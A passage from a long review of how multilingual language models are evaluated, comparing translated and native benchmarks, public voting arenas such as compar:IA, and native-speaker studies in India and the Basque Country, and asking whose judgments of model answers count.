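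That could still reflect local fit, since training on more Chinese text should improve both a model's answers and its exam results. But a Chinese developer may train its models on many exam questions like those in CMMLU, which could raise their scores without improving their answers. The Qwen models probably don't explain the whole gap. For them to explain all of it, translated MMLU would have to misrank each of the four by about 15 places, and CMMLU would have to rank them all correctly. Repeating the analysis without them would show how much they contributed.

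In the published Arena ratings, the French and Chinese rankings of the 30 models correlate at 0.85. French speakers' votes therefore predicted Chinese speakers' votes about as well as the best test did, and better than the Chinese exam. The French and German rankings correlate at 0.97. As in the Nordic and Baltic study, these correlations are higher partly because the models vary widely in size. Here they range from one or two billion parameters to 32 billion.

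### A different result for translated MMLU

In an earlier study, scores on translated exams correlated much more strongly with human preferences. *Towards Multilingual LLM Evaluation for European Languages* (Thellmann, Fromm and colleagues, 2024) compared 17 models' scores on DeepL translations with their Arena ratings from August 2024. For MMLU, the correlation was 0.80 in French and 0.86 in Polish, while Wu and colleagues found 0.40 in French.

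The gap between those two French results is about twice the gap between CMMLU and translated MMLU in Chinese. So the way researchers set up such a comparison can matter more than whether the exam is local. The two studies used different translations, different votes and different models. Thellmann's also covered a wider range of sizes, up to 70 billion parameters. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters most. (Even the source of the other translations is unclear. Wu and colleagues say they were made with Google Translate, and the 2024 study says ChatGPT.)

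The 2024 study also reports results for English, where translation can't explain a weak correlation. Averaged over five tests, scores correlated with votes at 0.62 in English, 0.74 in German, 0.75 in French, 0.78 in Spanish and 0.86 in Polish. Czech was lowest, at 0.43. If translation were the main reason that tests fail to predict preferences, English should have had the highest correlation.

### Basque tests and Basque voters

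The best evidence for native tests comes from the Basque Country, where Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025) set up an arena for Basque speakers for *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*. About 1,680 people cast 12,890 votes in two weeks. Voters judged content and language separately, and if the two judgments conflicted, they also judged overall quality.

Average scores on Basque tests correlated with the votes at more than 0.80. The correlation was especially strong for four tests originally written in Basque, which cover language proficiency, trivia, public exams and local knowledge. Scores on the local-knowledge questions predicted votes about as well when the researchers asked the questions in English. That suggests both the subject and the language of a question matter, perhaps because voters also asked about local topics.

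The models were an unusual set, though, because all but two were versions of Llama 3.1, and many differed mainly in how much Basque text and how many Basque instructions the team had trained them on. Any test that detects this training will agree with voters who notice bad Basque. The tests were less helpful for the harder problem a developer faces when choosing between products from different companies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat GPT-4o on every Basque test the team gave to both, native or translated, but voters put GPT-4o ahead, 1188 to 1153. They rated the two models' Basque about equally and preferred GPT-4o's content.

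The team's 70-billion-parameter model also beat GPT-4o on the questions about local knowledge, by 77.7% to 74.8%, but voters ranked it below both commercial models overall.

### Who votes

The Basque project asked voters to register their education and language level. Most had at least a bachelor's degree and spoke Basque natively or very well. The project offered prizes for activity, which attracted people who voted carelessly to win, and the organisers had to find and ban them.

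Arena's public data include much less information about its voters. Moondra and colleagues note that the data don't identify individual voters, so one enthusiast may have cast many votes. A vote in the French category might come from someone in Lyon, Montreal or Dakar, or from an American practising French. It may also come from someone testing models for work with a prompt translated from English. Wu and colleagues warn that Arena's users, many of whom come for research, may not share the general public's interests.

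Collecting more votes doesn't solve this problem. Suppose students prefer model A by 60% to 40% and everyone else prefers model B by the same margin. If students cast 80% of the votes, A wins 56% of them. If students are only 20% of the product's future users, A would win just 44% of those users' votes. More votes from the same mix of people would make the 56% more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 44%.

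Organisers who recruit panels of native speakers, as in the Indian evaluations, can choose who judges. Open voting sites can collect far more prompts that people wrote for their own purposes, but their organisers can't choose who votes.

### The French arena and the global one

Voters on a national site are more likely to live in the country. The French government opened compar:IA to the public in October 2024. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that the site had more than 250,000 votes by February 2026 and that about 89% of its prompts were in French. The site suggests prompts, but users choose them for fewer than 6% of queries.

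Its voters are self-selected too. The site requires no account, so there is no record of who they are, but schools and universities use it heavily. Science and education account for 32% of the topics. An online course in digital skills has added the site to its AI lessons, and the team expected this to bring in more than 1.5 million students in 2026. Some voters may therefore be students whose teachers told them to use the site.

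In the ranking of 16 June 2026, published on compar:IA's *From votes to a leaderboard*, models from the French company Mistral came second and third out of 112. The model in second place, Mistral Medium, owes much of its position to presentation, so its rank can't simply be put down to better French or knowledge of France. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) compared the live ranking in July with and without the site's adjustment for length and formatting, which estimates how much features such as bold text raise a model's chance of winning and removes that advantage. With the adjustment, Mistral Medium dropped from 2nd to 28th, and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 rose from 47th to 1st. Neither ranking is clearly the right one, since good formatting can make an answer more useful.

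Zilinskas and colleagues also compared the French site's unadjusted ranking with Arena's. The correlation with Arena's overall ranking was 0.79 across 49 models, so roughly one pair of models in five was in the opposite order. The correlation with Arena's French-language ranking was 0.78 across 40 models. The two correlations cover different sets of models, but they provide no evidence that a shared language brought the rankings closer together.

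Formatting explains little of the disagreement. When the researchers adjusted both overall rankings for style, the correlation rose only from 0.79 to 0.81. The rest could come from differences in the voters, their prompts or the models they compared, or from chance, and the data can't separate these.

Scores on GPQA Diamond, an English test of very hard science questions, predicted the French site's ranking almost as well as the votes of Arena's French speakers did. The correlation was 0.75 across 32 models, which still leaves many pairs of models in the wrong order. As with MGSM in Chinese, a test with no local content predicted the votes well, probably because stronger models tend to win votes on most subjects.

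The research group AI4Bharat launched a similar site in India in November 2025. Khan (2025), in *Indic LLM-Arena*, says users can speak their prompts, type Indian languages in Latin letters, or mix languages in one sentence, as many Indians do. This could bring in people whom a text-only site would miss. AI4Bharat promised a public ranking once there were enough votes, but the launch post included no results to compare with Arena's.

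## Pariksha and Samiksha, two evaluations by native speakers in India

In Pariksha and Samiksha, two large projects in India, native speakers of Indian languages wrote the prompts and judged the answers. Both projects paid their raters and found them through Karya, an Indian company that pays people to do small data tasks and recruits mainly in rural and marginalised communities.

Microsoft's research lab in India worked on both Pariksha, which ran in 2024, and Samiksha, which followed in 2025. Sunayana Sitaram, a researcher at the lab, describes Samiksha on her Microsoft page as an expansion of Pariksha. Karya says Samiksha grew out of a concern that many AI evaluations have little to do with how people use the models.

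### Twenty prompts in each of ten languages

For Pariksha, native speakers at Karya and on the research team wrote 20 prompts in each of ten languages: Bengali, Gujarati, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Odia, Punjabi, Tamil and Telugu. Five prompts in each language were about health, five about money and ten about local culture. The health and money prompts were similar across languages, and some, such as one about the difference between a debit card and a credit card, would suit almost any country. The cultural prompts were more specific to a region. One in Kannada asks why film actors don't rise to prominence in politics in Karnataka as they do in neighbouring states, and one in Telugu asks why a woman's parents traditionally pay for the birth of her first child.

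Watts and colleagues tested 30 models, 12 to 20 in each language, and compared every pair of models in a language on every prompt. The 20 models tested in Hindi make 190 pairs, which gives 3,800 comparisons across 20 prompts. Repeating 10% of these with the two answers swapped brought the total to 4,180, and three people judged each comparison.

This explains why there were so few prompts. Samiksha later collected more than 2,000 questions in each language, and evaluating 2,000 Hindi questions with the same design would take about 1.25 million judgments.

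Raters also scored answers one at a time. They gave up to two points for language, up to two for how well the answer followed the prompt, and one if it contained no invented facts. Together, the two tasks produced about 91,000 human judgments. The majority verdict counted, and if all three raters gave different verdicts, the comparison counted as a tie.

The raters worked on smartphones, so the team limited answers to 300 words. For each comparison, the raters recorded a spoken reason for their choice. The organisers discouraged ties and asked raters to pick the better answer even when both were good.

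On the pairwise comparisons, Fleiss' kappa among the raters was 0.54 overall, 0.50 on the cultural prompts and 0.57 on the others. They agreed 67% of the time on cultural prompts and 73% on the rest. Local people differed slightly more about culture, which makes sense because two Telugu speakers from different districts may know different customs. On the standalone ratings, kappa was 0.49, and the type of prompt made almost no difference.

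### Who the raters were and what they earned

Workers earned 10 rupees per judgment and took about five minutes on each, so they made about 120 rupees, or two Canadian dollars, an hour. Cohere paid the Aya model's raters 30 Canadian dollars an hour. Watts and colleagues say that Karya pays several times the Indian minimum wage. If Karya paid 10 rupees for every judgment, wages for the whole evaluation came to about 910,000 rupees, or roughly $11,000, not including recruitment, training and supervision.

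The team recorded nothing about the workers except that they were native speakers, though Watts and colleagues say in a summary on Microsoft's website that the workers "represent the average Indian". Karya's recruitment in general focuses on rural and marginalised communities, but there is no record of how many of these particular workers lived in villages.

The pilot for Samiksha, which covered health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, did record such details. Hamna and colleagues report that its 15 question writers were aged 19 to 36. Eleven were women, all but one had gone to university, and all used chatbots regularly. Twelve of them were also among the 23 people who later judged the answers. This panel is reasonable for a chatbot aimed at young graduates, but a 60-year-old farmer might prefer quite different answers.

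### Where the Indian models came

Twenty of Pariksha's 30 models had extra training in Indian languages. Most were small models built on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B or Gemma 7B. All the models are now long out of date, but the pattern is still interesting.

In the pairwise comparisons, GPT-4o came first in seven languages and Llama 3 70B in the other three. The Indian models mostly finished in the middle, and the three small models without Indian training came at or near the bottom. In Telugu, for example, AryaBhatta-GemmaOrca, an Indian model built on Gemma 7B, had an Elo rating of 1,276, against 784 for Gemma 7B itself. With that gap, the Indian model should take about 94% of the points in comparisons between the two.

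In Kannada, two Indian models came second and third, ahead of both GPT-4o and GPT-4, so local training could sometimes make up for a large difference in model size. The study cannot show whether the Indian prompts contributed to this, because the team did not run the same models on prompts from elsewhere.

### From interviews to 23,785 questions

For the full *Samiksha* study, Bhat, Hamna and colleagues first interviewed 14 civil society organisations that work in health, law, finance or education. (Their counts by subject add up to 13.) Seven had already launched chatbots, so they had seen what people ask. The researchers grouped the interview notes into themes, such as child health, inheritance, loans and career guidance.

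Karya's workers then wrote questions on each theme. Their trainers asked for questions that the workers were curious about and that a person might naturally ask an expert or a chatbot. Language experts rejected questions that were too general, sounded like exam questions, or copied the examples.

The final set has 23,785 questions, or about 540 per subject in each of 11 languages. The languages are Pariksha's except Odia, plus Assamese and Indian English. In one Marathi question, the writer's relatives want a doctor in the family, but the writer prefers computers and asks how to decide. A Punjabi question asks which organisation to contact when a pension doesn't arrive on time.

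Asking people to write questions introduces its own biases. In the pilot, an example about snakebite prompted several questions about rat bites. Hamna and colleagues also noticed that the questions people wrote for the project tended to be less urgent than those users bring to a chatbot.

Bhat and colleagues do not report what they paid. At the pilot's rates of 10 rupees per question and 20 per judgment, the questions would have cost about 240,000 rupees and the study's roughly 150,000 human judgments about 3 million. The total would be around $37,000, again excluding training and supervision.

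### How advice became criteria

The Collective Intelligence Project, an American organisation that helped design Samiksha, gives an example of why the researchers consulted local groups in its post *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit*. A woman tells a chatbot, in a mixture of Hindi and English, that her husband sometimes hits her. She doesn't want to send him to jail, but she wants to be safe. The chatbot answers in English, citing a section of India's domestic violence law and telling her which official she can complain to.

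The post calls this answer technically correct but says it ignores her dilemma. A version informed by a helpline counsellor's experience offers the number of a confidential women's helpline that is open all day. Another, drawing on legal organisations, explains that a court can order her husband not to hurt her without sending him to jail. The example is an illustration, not a result from the evaluation.

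The organisations sometimes disagreed about what makes a good answer. In the pilot, one favoured reassuring, even slightly optimistic answers, while another wanted complete facts with references. Some reported that community health workers liked short answers and patients liked longer ones. The organisations also wanted chatbots to ask for missing details before giving advice, but a test in which each model gives a single answer provides little opportunity to do so.

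The pilot's raters found it hard to judge whether an answer was accurate because they were not doctors, so the full study asked raters whether they would trust the answer. It also added a question about local knowledge. The table shows the four criteria and how the researchers turned the raters' choices into points.

| Criterion | What the rater chooses | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Any of four problems: irrelevant information, an incomplete answer, too long or repetitive, too short or missing details | 3 for no problems, 2 for one, 1 for two or more |
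| Language | Any of four problems: spelling or grammar mistakes, bad word choice, poor flow, hard to understand | 3 for no problems, 2 for one, 1 for two or more |
| Trust | Would trust it completely, only after checking, or not without an expert | 3, 2 or 1 |
| Local knowledge | Complete, partial or no understanding of the rater's local context | 3, 2 or 1 |

The overall score is the average of the four. Raters could also say that a question would not come up where they live. Bhat and colleagues coded this answer as −1 and don't say whether they left it out of the averages. If they included it, even a few such answers would have lowered a model's score noticeably.

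Trust scores don't necessarily reflect accuracy. A rater could give three points to a wrong answer that sounds confident, while a sensible person who always checks legal advice would give only two to a correct answer about property law.

Eleven experts from six organisations also discussed selected answers in workshops. A participant from Nagaland, in India's north-east, said the models recommended courses in digital technology, while young people there generally hope to move to a bigger city and train in beauty and spa work. Finance experts said many answers assumed access to a bank, although most people in the communities they serve borrow informally. Health experts objected to answers that suggested yoga or home remedies alongside a visit to the doctor, because frightened people might try the remedy and put off the visit.

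The Collective Intelligence Project says the experts' judgments matched those of the workers. Bhat and colleagues give no figures for this, and the workshops mainly used English questions and answers.

### Last in one ranking, second in the other

Seventeen models answered the questions in up to 400 words, and people judged the answers from 14 of the models. The researchers left out the other three because their answers were unusable, including one that replied in Latin letters. The table shows which models came first and last on each measure. Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-Next are from Alibaba, Gemma 3 27B is from Google, and Kimi K2 is from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

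| Measure | First | Last | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone, overall | Qwen3-235B | GPT-5 | 0.25 |
| Standalone, content | Qwen3-235B | Aya Expanse 32B | 0.23 |
| Standalone, language | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-5 | 0.26 |
| Standalone, trust | Qwen3-Next | GPT-5 | Smaller |
| Standalone, local knowledge | Kimi K2 | Aya Expanse 32B | 0.30 |
| Pairwise comparison | Gemma 3 27B | Aya Expanse 32B | 54.5% against 28.1% of comparisons won |

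A different model scores highest on each of the four criteria, so a developer who cared only about local knowledge would choose a different model from one who cared only about good language. Aya Expanse did poorly because it officially supports only two of the 11 languages, English and Hindi.

GPT-5 came last of 14 on the standalone ratings but second in the pairwise comparisons, close behind Gemma. It did not make the top five in any language on the standalone ratings, but it came first in Kannada and Telugu in the pairwise comparisons.

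GPT-5 scored 0.25 lower than Qwen3-235B on a scale from 1 to 3. The overall score averages four criteria, so this gap is equivalent to the average GPT-5 answer losing one more point on one criterion, for example because the rater noticed one more problem. The gap is too large to be due to chance. With 1,000 independent ratings of each model, its standard error would be about 0.04 even if the scores were as spread out as the scale allows. However, the bottom five models had similar scores, so GPT-5's rank of 14th rather than 11th means little.

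Five models had about 4,000 standalone ratings each, and the rest had about 1,000. A smaller sample makes an average less precise but doesn't by itself raise or lower it. The averages could be skewed if the smaller samples contained more answers in languages where scores are high, such as Hindi, or came from more generous raters. Bhat and colleagues do not report correcting for this. But GPT-5 was also among the bottom three in each of the four subjects, so an unlucky mix of questions is unlikely to explain its low ranking.

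A better explanation is the style of GPT-5's answers. The researchers read 4,749 rated answers from five models and found GPT-5's wordy, abstract and full of jargon and abbreviations. They also noticed language problems outside English and too little advice that an Indian user could act on. In one Indian English question, a badly paid worker whose contract doesn't state a salary feels unable to quit. GPT-5 suggested talking to HR, resigning and asking for a final settlement, or claiming unpaid wages under labour law. The researchers thought this took too little account of the worker's position.

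This reading covered mostly answers with middling or low scores, so it helps explain why raters marked GPT-5 down but not why they so often preferred it to other models.

### What each format rewards

On the standalone form, an answer starts with full marks for content and language and loses points for problems. Raters cannot record that it was unusually thorough. A spelling mistake lowers the score as much as a passage that is hard to understand, and a long answer has more room for mistakes. In a pairwise comparison, raters can decide for themselves how much each strength and weakness matters.

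Suppose one answer to the question about the contract explains the law and lists three offices that can help. It is too long (2 for content), and it uses some odd words and doesn't flow well (1 for language). The rater would trust it after checking (2) and thinks it fits India perfectly (3), so it averages 2. A shorter answer leaves out the offices (2) but reads well (3). The rater would also trust it after checking (2) and thinks it partly fits India (2), so it averages 2.25. The second answer scores higher, but a worker who needs help might well choose the first.

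GPT-5's answers may have lost points on the form and won comparisons because they were long. Raters in Pariksha slightly preferred longer answers when they compared two. Nobody has tested whether length had the same effect in Samiksha, which would require comparing GPT-5's answers with shorter versions of them.

The instructions for the two formats may also have differed. In the pilot, raters had detailed guidelines for the standalone ratings but used only their personal preference for the pairwise comparisons. Bhat and colleagues describe the pairwise task in the full study as picking the better answer, while the Collective Intelligence Project says that raters had criteria to refer to. If the pilot's approach carried over, the format and the criteria changed together, and either could have changed GPT-5's position.

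Raters also seem to have been harsher when comparing two answers than when scoring single ones. They called both answers bad in 23.8% of comparisons and both good in only 0.6%, although the average standalone score was 2.57 out of 3. An instruction to choose a winner when both answers are good, like the one in Pariksha, would explain why "both good" was so rare, but not why raters rejected both answers so often.

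Much of the disagreement over GPT-5 is between the two evaluation formats. Bhat and colleagues call GPT-5's result a paradox and present it as a disagreement between people and model judges, which ranked GPT-5 first, but people also ranked it near the top when they compared answers directly.

### The same problem in Pariksha

Bhat and colleagues don't say whether the same workers judged the same answers in both formats, so different raters or questions could partly explain GPT-5's fall. Pariksha is better evidence on this point because its raters judged the same answers in both formats. Watts and colleagues publish both rankings for every language, and some models' positions differ greatly between the two.

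| Language | Model | Place in pairwise comparison | Place in standalone rating | Number of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17th | 5th | 20 |
| Hindi | Aya 23 35B | 2nd | 9th | 20 |
| Kannada | Llama 3 8B | 10th | 2nd | 14 |
| Bengali | GPT-4 | 4th | 9th | 15 |
| Malayalam | GPT-4o | 1st | 4th | 14 |

In Hindi, the two formats rank 34 of the 190 model pairs in opposite orders, which gives a Kendall's tau of about 0.63. In the Southeast Asian study, the tau between rankings from a machine-translated test and rankings from local questions was 0.70. The two figures cover different models and languages, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the format can matter as much as the origin of the prompts.

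Twenty prompts are too few for a precise ranking, but both rankings use the same prompts and answers, so an unlucky choice of prompts can't explain why they differ. The remaining explanations are the format and some inconsistency among the raters.

GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the opposite pattern to GPT-5. Its Hindi answers scored 4.5 out of 5 when rated alone, with nearly perfect language, but usually lost in comparisons with other models' answers. Aya 23 35B usually won, even though raters found invented facts in eight of its 20 answers, compared with five for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Raters had to look things up online for the standalone ratings, and may have overlooked some of these mistakes when they only had to choose between two answers. When both answers contained invented facts, they still picked a winner 53% of the time.

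The format also changed the winner in three of the ten languages. In Gujarati, Malayalam and Odia, GPT-4o came first in the pairwise comparisons and Llama 3 70B came first on the standalone ratings. GPT-4o's language score was at least half a point lower than Llama's in all three, which accounts for most of the difference in their totals. Raters seem to have noticed that GPT-4o's language was worse and preferred its answers anyway. The same could have happened with GPT-5, which had the lowest language score of the 14 models in Samiksha.

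In the Samiksha pilot, however, people ranked three models in broadly the same order in both formats, with Qwen3-235B first, the Indian model Sarvam-M second and Llama 3.1 405B last.

Neither format is always better. People normally see one chatbot answer at a time, which favours standalone ratings. But the researchers weighted language and local knowledge equally, and users might not. A health charity that worries about harmful mistakes has good reason to count faults, while a company that wants people to choose its chatbot over a rival's may learn more from pairwise comparisons. Showing raters two answers together and having them grade each one, as *MENLO* did, prevents the two results from contradicting each other.

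In Samiksha, GPT-5 came second in the pairwise evaluation and last in the standalone one, though both used local prompts and local raters. If the pairwise evaluation had used translated prompts, a developer would probably have concluded that they hid GPT-5's weaknesses in Indian languages. Anyone comparing translated and local evaluations could therefore attribute to translation a difference that can arise without it.

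### Answers meant for Bangladesh

Bengali is the main language of both Bangladesh and the Indian state of West Bengal. One question in Samiksha is why paying an electricity bill online saves money and whether it is safe. The answer recommends bKash, Nagad and Rocket, which are payment services in Bangladesh. Someone in Kolkata would use UPI, India's instant payment system, or an app such as PhonePe.

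Another question is whether an employee can take paid leave for training, and the answer cited Bangladeshi labour law. A third is about a dress that arrived in the wrong size from an online shop, and the answer mixed up authorities in the two countries.

Answers like these may be in perfect Bengali, and a rater in Dhaka might find the advice on electricity bills excellent, but a rater in Kolkata would see that it is useless there.

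The rater matters more here than the prompt. The question about the electricity bill doesn't mention India, and a similar question translated from English into Bengali could produce the same mistake. Everyday subjects like this are more likely to come up when native speakers write their own questions, but a rater still has to know the place to notice that the answer is wrong.

The poor answers were partly due to the prompts, which did not say where the user lived. Bhat and colleagues accept this and suggest that a good answer would sometimes begin with a question about the user's location. In one Kannada prompt, the user asked what services the health centre in their village offers and whether it performs operations, without naming the village. The answer began as if it were about that particular centre and then listed general information.

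The researchers do not say how often the models assumed the wrong country, so it is unclear whether this affected any model's rank. Scores for local knowledge varied more between models than scores for the other criteria, but the gap between the best and worst models was only slightly larger for local knowledge (0.30) than for language (0.26).

### No translated prompts

Neither Pariksha nor Samiksha tested the models on translated prompts, so neither shows that translation would have changed the rankings. With translated prompts, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B might still have led Pariksha, and GPT-5 might still have placed last in one Samiksha ranking and second in another.

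The pilot came closest, since its workers adapted 260 English questions from chatbot logs into each of the three languages, besides writing new ones. But Hamna and colleagues left all 780 out of the evaluation. Many came from longer conversations and made little sense alone, and some mentioned medicines or government schemes that were hard to translate. One question was how to take "the shadow pill", probably a mistranslation of Chhaya, an Indian contraceptive whose name means "shadow".

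Samiksha's questions could be used for a proper test of how translation affects model rankings. The same workers could judge the same models on its Indian English questions, translated into Hindi, and on the questions that Hindi speakers wrote, using one format and one set of criteria. Both sets would be about life in India, so a difference in ranking between them would point more clearly to the translation. Adding translated American questions would then show how much the subject matter contributes to such differences.

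## The same answers judged by local and outside raters

Pariksha and Samiksha used only local raters, so they can't show whether it matters where raters live. Few researchers have shown the same answers to people in different places, and most of them asked raters about something narrower than preference, such as whether a picture looks typical of a region or whether a chatbot's reply is safe.

### Pictures of storefronts and cooking pots

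Hall, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, showed people in Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia the same pictures of bags, cars, cooking pots, dogs, plates of food and storefronts. Some were photographs taken in the three regions, and two image generators made the rest from prompts such as "car in Africa". The team assigned each picture to one of the 15 to 25 raters in each region and collected more than 65,000 judgments.

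In one task, raters said which regions the object and the background in a picture could have come from. Raters usually recognised photographs of their own region more often than outsiders did. Results for generated pictures were mixed, apparently because the generators often produced clichés. Outsiders were more willing than residents to accept very simple cooking pots as typical of Southeast Asia, meat and potatoes as typical of Europe, and rural scenes with rudimentary buildings as typical of Africa. Residents more often recognised ordinary things from their region, such as a plain bag or a car on an unremarkable street.

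Twenty-three raters later explained how they made their judgments. One in Southeast Asia looked for "classy or elegant" places when judging whether a background was European. Others searched Google for pictures, which may have given them stereotypical images.

The finding about stereotypes comes mainly from looking through pictures on which the groups disagreed, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. Each picture had only one rater per region, so the study also can't show how often two people in the same region would have disagreed. They probably would have sometimes, since a few local raters didn't recognise cooking pots in photographs taken by people from their own region.

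Raters in all three regions ranked the two image generators in the same order. They found that LDM 2.1 left out the requested object more often than the other generator but produced pictures that looked more typical of the region. Two generators are too few to prove much, but raters can disagree about many individual pictures and still rank the systems the same way.

Ratings of pictures are only a rough guide to ratings of text. An outsider who accepts a village street as typical of Africa might also accept a written answer that assumes every Kenyan lives in a village. But many local faults in text involve facts, not clichés. The Bengali answer that recommended Bangladeshi payment services to someone in Kolkata looks sensible to anyone who doesn't know which services work there. Outsiders could miss more in text than in pictures, or less if they look things up. The picture raters were also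 mostly judging what was typical rather than what they would like to use.

### Safety ratings in India and the United States

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes English conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The team recruited 93 raters in India and 80 in the United States to judge 990 of these conversations. Raters answered 24 questions about whether the chatbot's last reply was harmful, biased, misleading or political, and each conversation had 60 to 70 raters instead of the usual three to five. Many of the conversations are mild. In one that *SimBench* (2025) reproduces, the user says everything is fine and the chatbot answers, "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though."

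In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023), Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues compared the two countries using what appear to be the same ratings. They turned each rater's answers about a conversation into 72 yes-or-no entries, three for each question (safe, unsafe and unsure), and calculated the share of entries on which two raters differed. Each question the raters answered differently changes two entries, so this share can be converted into a number of questions.

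| Pair of raters | Questions out of 24 answered differently, on average |
|---|---|
| Both in the United States | 1.1 |
| Both in India | 2.3 |
| Two women in India | 1.7 |
| Two men in India | 3.1 |
| Both in the United States, first recruitment pool | 0.7 |
| Both in the United States, second recruitment pool | 1.6 |

Indian raters disagreed with one another about twice as much as American raters did, which is the clearest difference between the countries. If each conversation had equal numbers of raters from both countries, the average for all pairs implies that an American and an Indian disagreed on roughly 1.7 questions. So an Indian rater disagreed less with a typical American than with another Indian.

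The disagreement figure for mixed pairs is 1.7, the same as the average of the two same-country figures. It would be higher if raters in the two countries had systematically different ideas of what is safe, so the average difference in their standards must be small. They could still differ widely on a few conversations, because that would hardly affect an average over 990 conversations and 24 questions.

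Some of the disagreement came from individual raters being inconsistent. Nineteen people rated conversations twice, four months apart. Eleven of them contradicted themselves at least ten times, including one who did so 3,199 times.

The Indian raters may also have disagreed more because the conversations were in English. In *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026), two Indonesian raters' scores correlated at 0.7 to 0.9 for stories in Indonesian, but for stories in English the correlation was as low as 0.2 on fluency and coherence. This result comes from only one pair of raters, but it is a reason not to attribute all of the Indian raters' disagreement to a wider range of opinions about safety.

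DICES covers a single chatbot, so it can't show whether Indians and Americans would rank several models differently.

### Whose votes count in PRISM

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) tested rankings directly. In late 2023, the researchers had 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, talk to 21 models in English. Participants wrote their own messages, and the researchers asked them to spend some conversations on their values and some on controversial subjects. Up to four models replied to each opening message in about 50 words, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

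The ranking of the 21 models changed with the participants' region. Compared with the ranking from everyone's votes, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among participants in the United States, a small Llama model was seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B was seven places higher in Africa.

But small groups can produce large shifts by chance. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the scores varied so much that the ten best models were hard to tell apart. At least 600 of the 1,500 participants were in the British and American samples, leaving at most 900 for the rest of the world. The average participant rated only 14 of the models. To check for chance, one could compare each region's ranking with rankings from random groups of the same size.

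The participants also rated replies to their own questions, so the prompts changed along with the raters. The subject of a conversation affected the ranking too. Zephyr 7B did well on controversial subjects but not when people could ask about anything, and Claude 2 did the opposite. The researchers reduced this problem by giving each type of conversation equal weight. People from different backgrounds also often asked similar things, though not always. Americans, for example, asked about abortion more than participants anywhere else. A model could still have gained places in Africa because of what people there asked rather than how they judged the replies.

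### One set of answers in five countries

In Meta's Community Alignment project, people in five countries judged the same answers. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*). The samples matched each country's adults on age, gender, education and region.

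The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts in English, such as one asking for a headline about a holiday in Miami. Professional translators put the prompts and answers into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi, leaving out a few that made no sense abroad, including one about the SAT, an American university entrance test. Each participant saw 20 prompts with four short answers to each and picked the best. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B wrote all four. One was its default answer, and the researchers had it write the other three to reflect different values, for instance one more religious and traditional, one more secular and one in between.

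People in all five countries varied widely in the values they preferred, and the spread looked much the same in each country. This is surprising because two of the value scales came from the World Values Survey, where countries differ a great deal on them. But the survey's questions are about God, abortion and national pride, while these prompts were about things like productivity tips. Zhang and colleagues suggest that everyday subjects explain the similarity. Another reason may be that all the prompts were first written in English and had to make sense in five countries.

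This result leaves out every case in which someone picked the default answer. Americans picked it 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%, so the comparison of values uses 39% of the American choices and 65% of the Indian ones.

The 26-point gap between the United States and India is the largest between countries in any of these studies, and its cause is unclear. Careless answering seems unlikely to explain all of it. Someone picking at random would choose the default 25% of the time, so if Indians who read carefully liked it as much as Americans did, about 72% of the Indian choices would have to be random to bring the figure down to 35%. The default answer may have translated badly into Hindi, or Indians may have liked its style or values less. Half the Indian participants read English, and comparing them with the Hindi readers would help show whether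 translation mattered, though participants chose their language and the two groups probably differ in other ways.

Since every answer came from one model, the survey can't show whether countries would rank models differently. But it does suggest why ordinary tests might miss differences between raters. Zhang and colleagues had 21 models answer the same prompts and found that, in English, nearly all of them leaned towards secular answers that stress personal freedom. A rater who prefers religious answers can't show that preference if both models being compared give secular ones.

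### Differences within countries and between them

These results support a common objection to sorting raters by country, which is that people in one country may differ more from one another than from people elsewhere.

The broadest test of this involves offensive language rather than chatbot answers. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, analysed 4,554 social media posts that about 4,300 people in 21 countries had rated for offensiveness. They grouped the countries into eight regions and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as kappa. Alpha ranged from 0.087 to 0.143 among people in the same region, and from 0.087 to 0.113 between people in a region and people outside it. People in sub-Saharan Africa agreed slightly more with one another (0.142) than with outsiders (0.104), while in the region that included China there was no difference.

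Both figures are very low. Knowing which region a rater comes from therefore says little about how that person will rate a post.

Local people can disagree even about their own country. For *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), two native speakers in each country rated how culturally sensitive each test item was there, from 1 to 5. Their agreement averaged only 0.50 on weighted kappa, which penalizes small disagreements less than large ones.

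Differences between groups within a country can also be large. In one DICES conversation, a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully says it will wait. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, report that 70% of the Black raters and 36% of the White raters, all living in the United States, called this unsafe. The researchers chose this example to illustrate the difference, and each group had only about two dozen raters. Across all the conversations, ethnicity alone made no clear difference, but older raters called fewer replies safe.

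However, the choice of country can still affect how models rank. Suppose 55% of people in one country prefer model A to model B, and 45% do in another country of the same size. Two people from the same country will agree 50.5% of the time, and two people from different countries will agree 49.5% of the time. Model A wins in the first country and loses in the second, even though country accounts for just 1% of the variation in votes.

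A developer who cares about the ranking therefore needs the average preference in each country. Even with 200 independent votes per country, a test would detect this ten-point difference only about half the time. Panels commonly have two or three native speakers per language, which gives them almost no chance of detecting it.

### Who counts as a local rater

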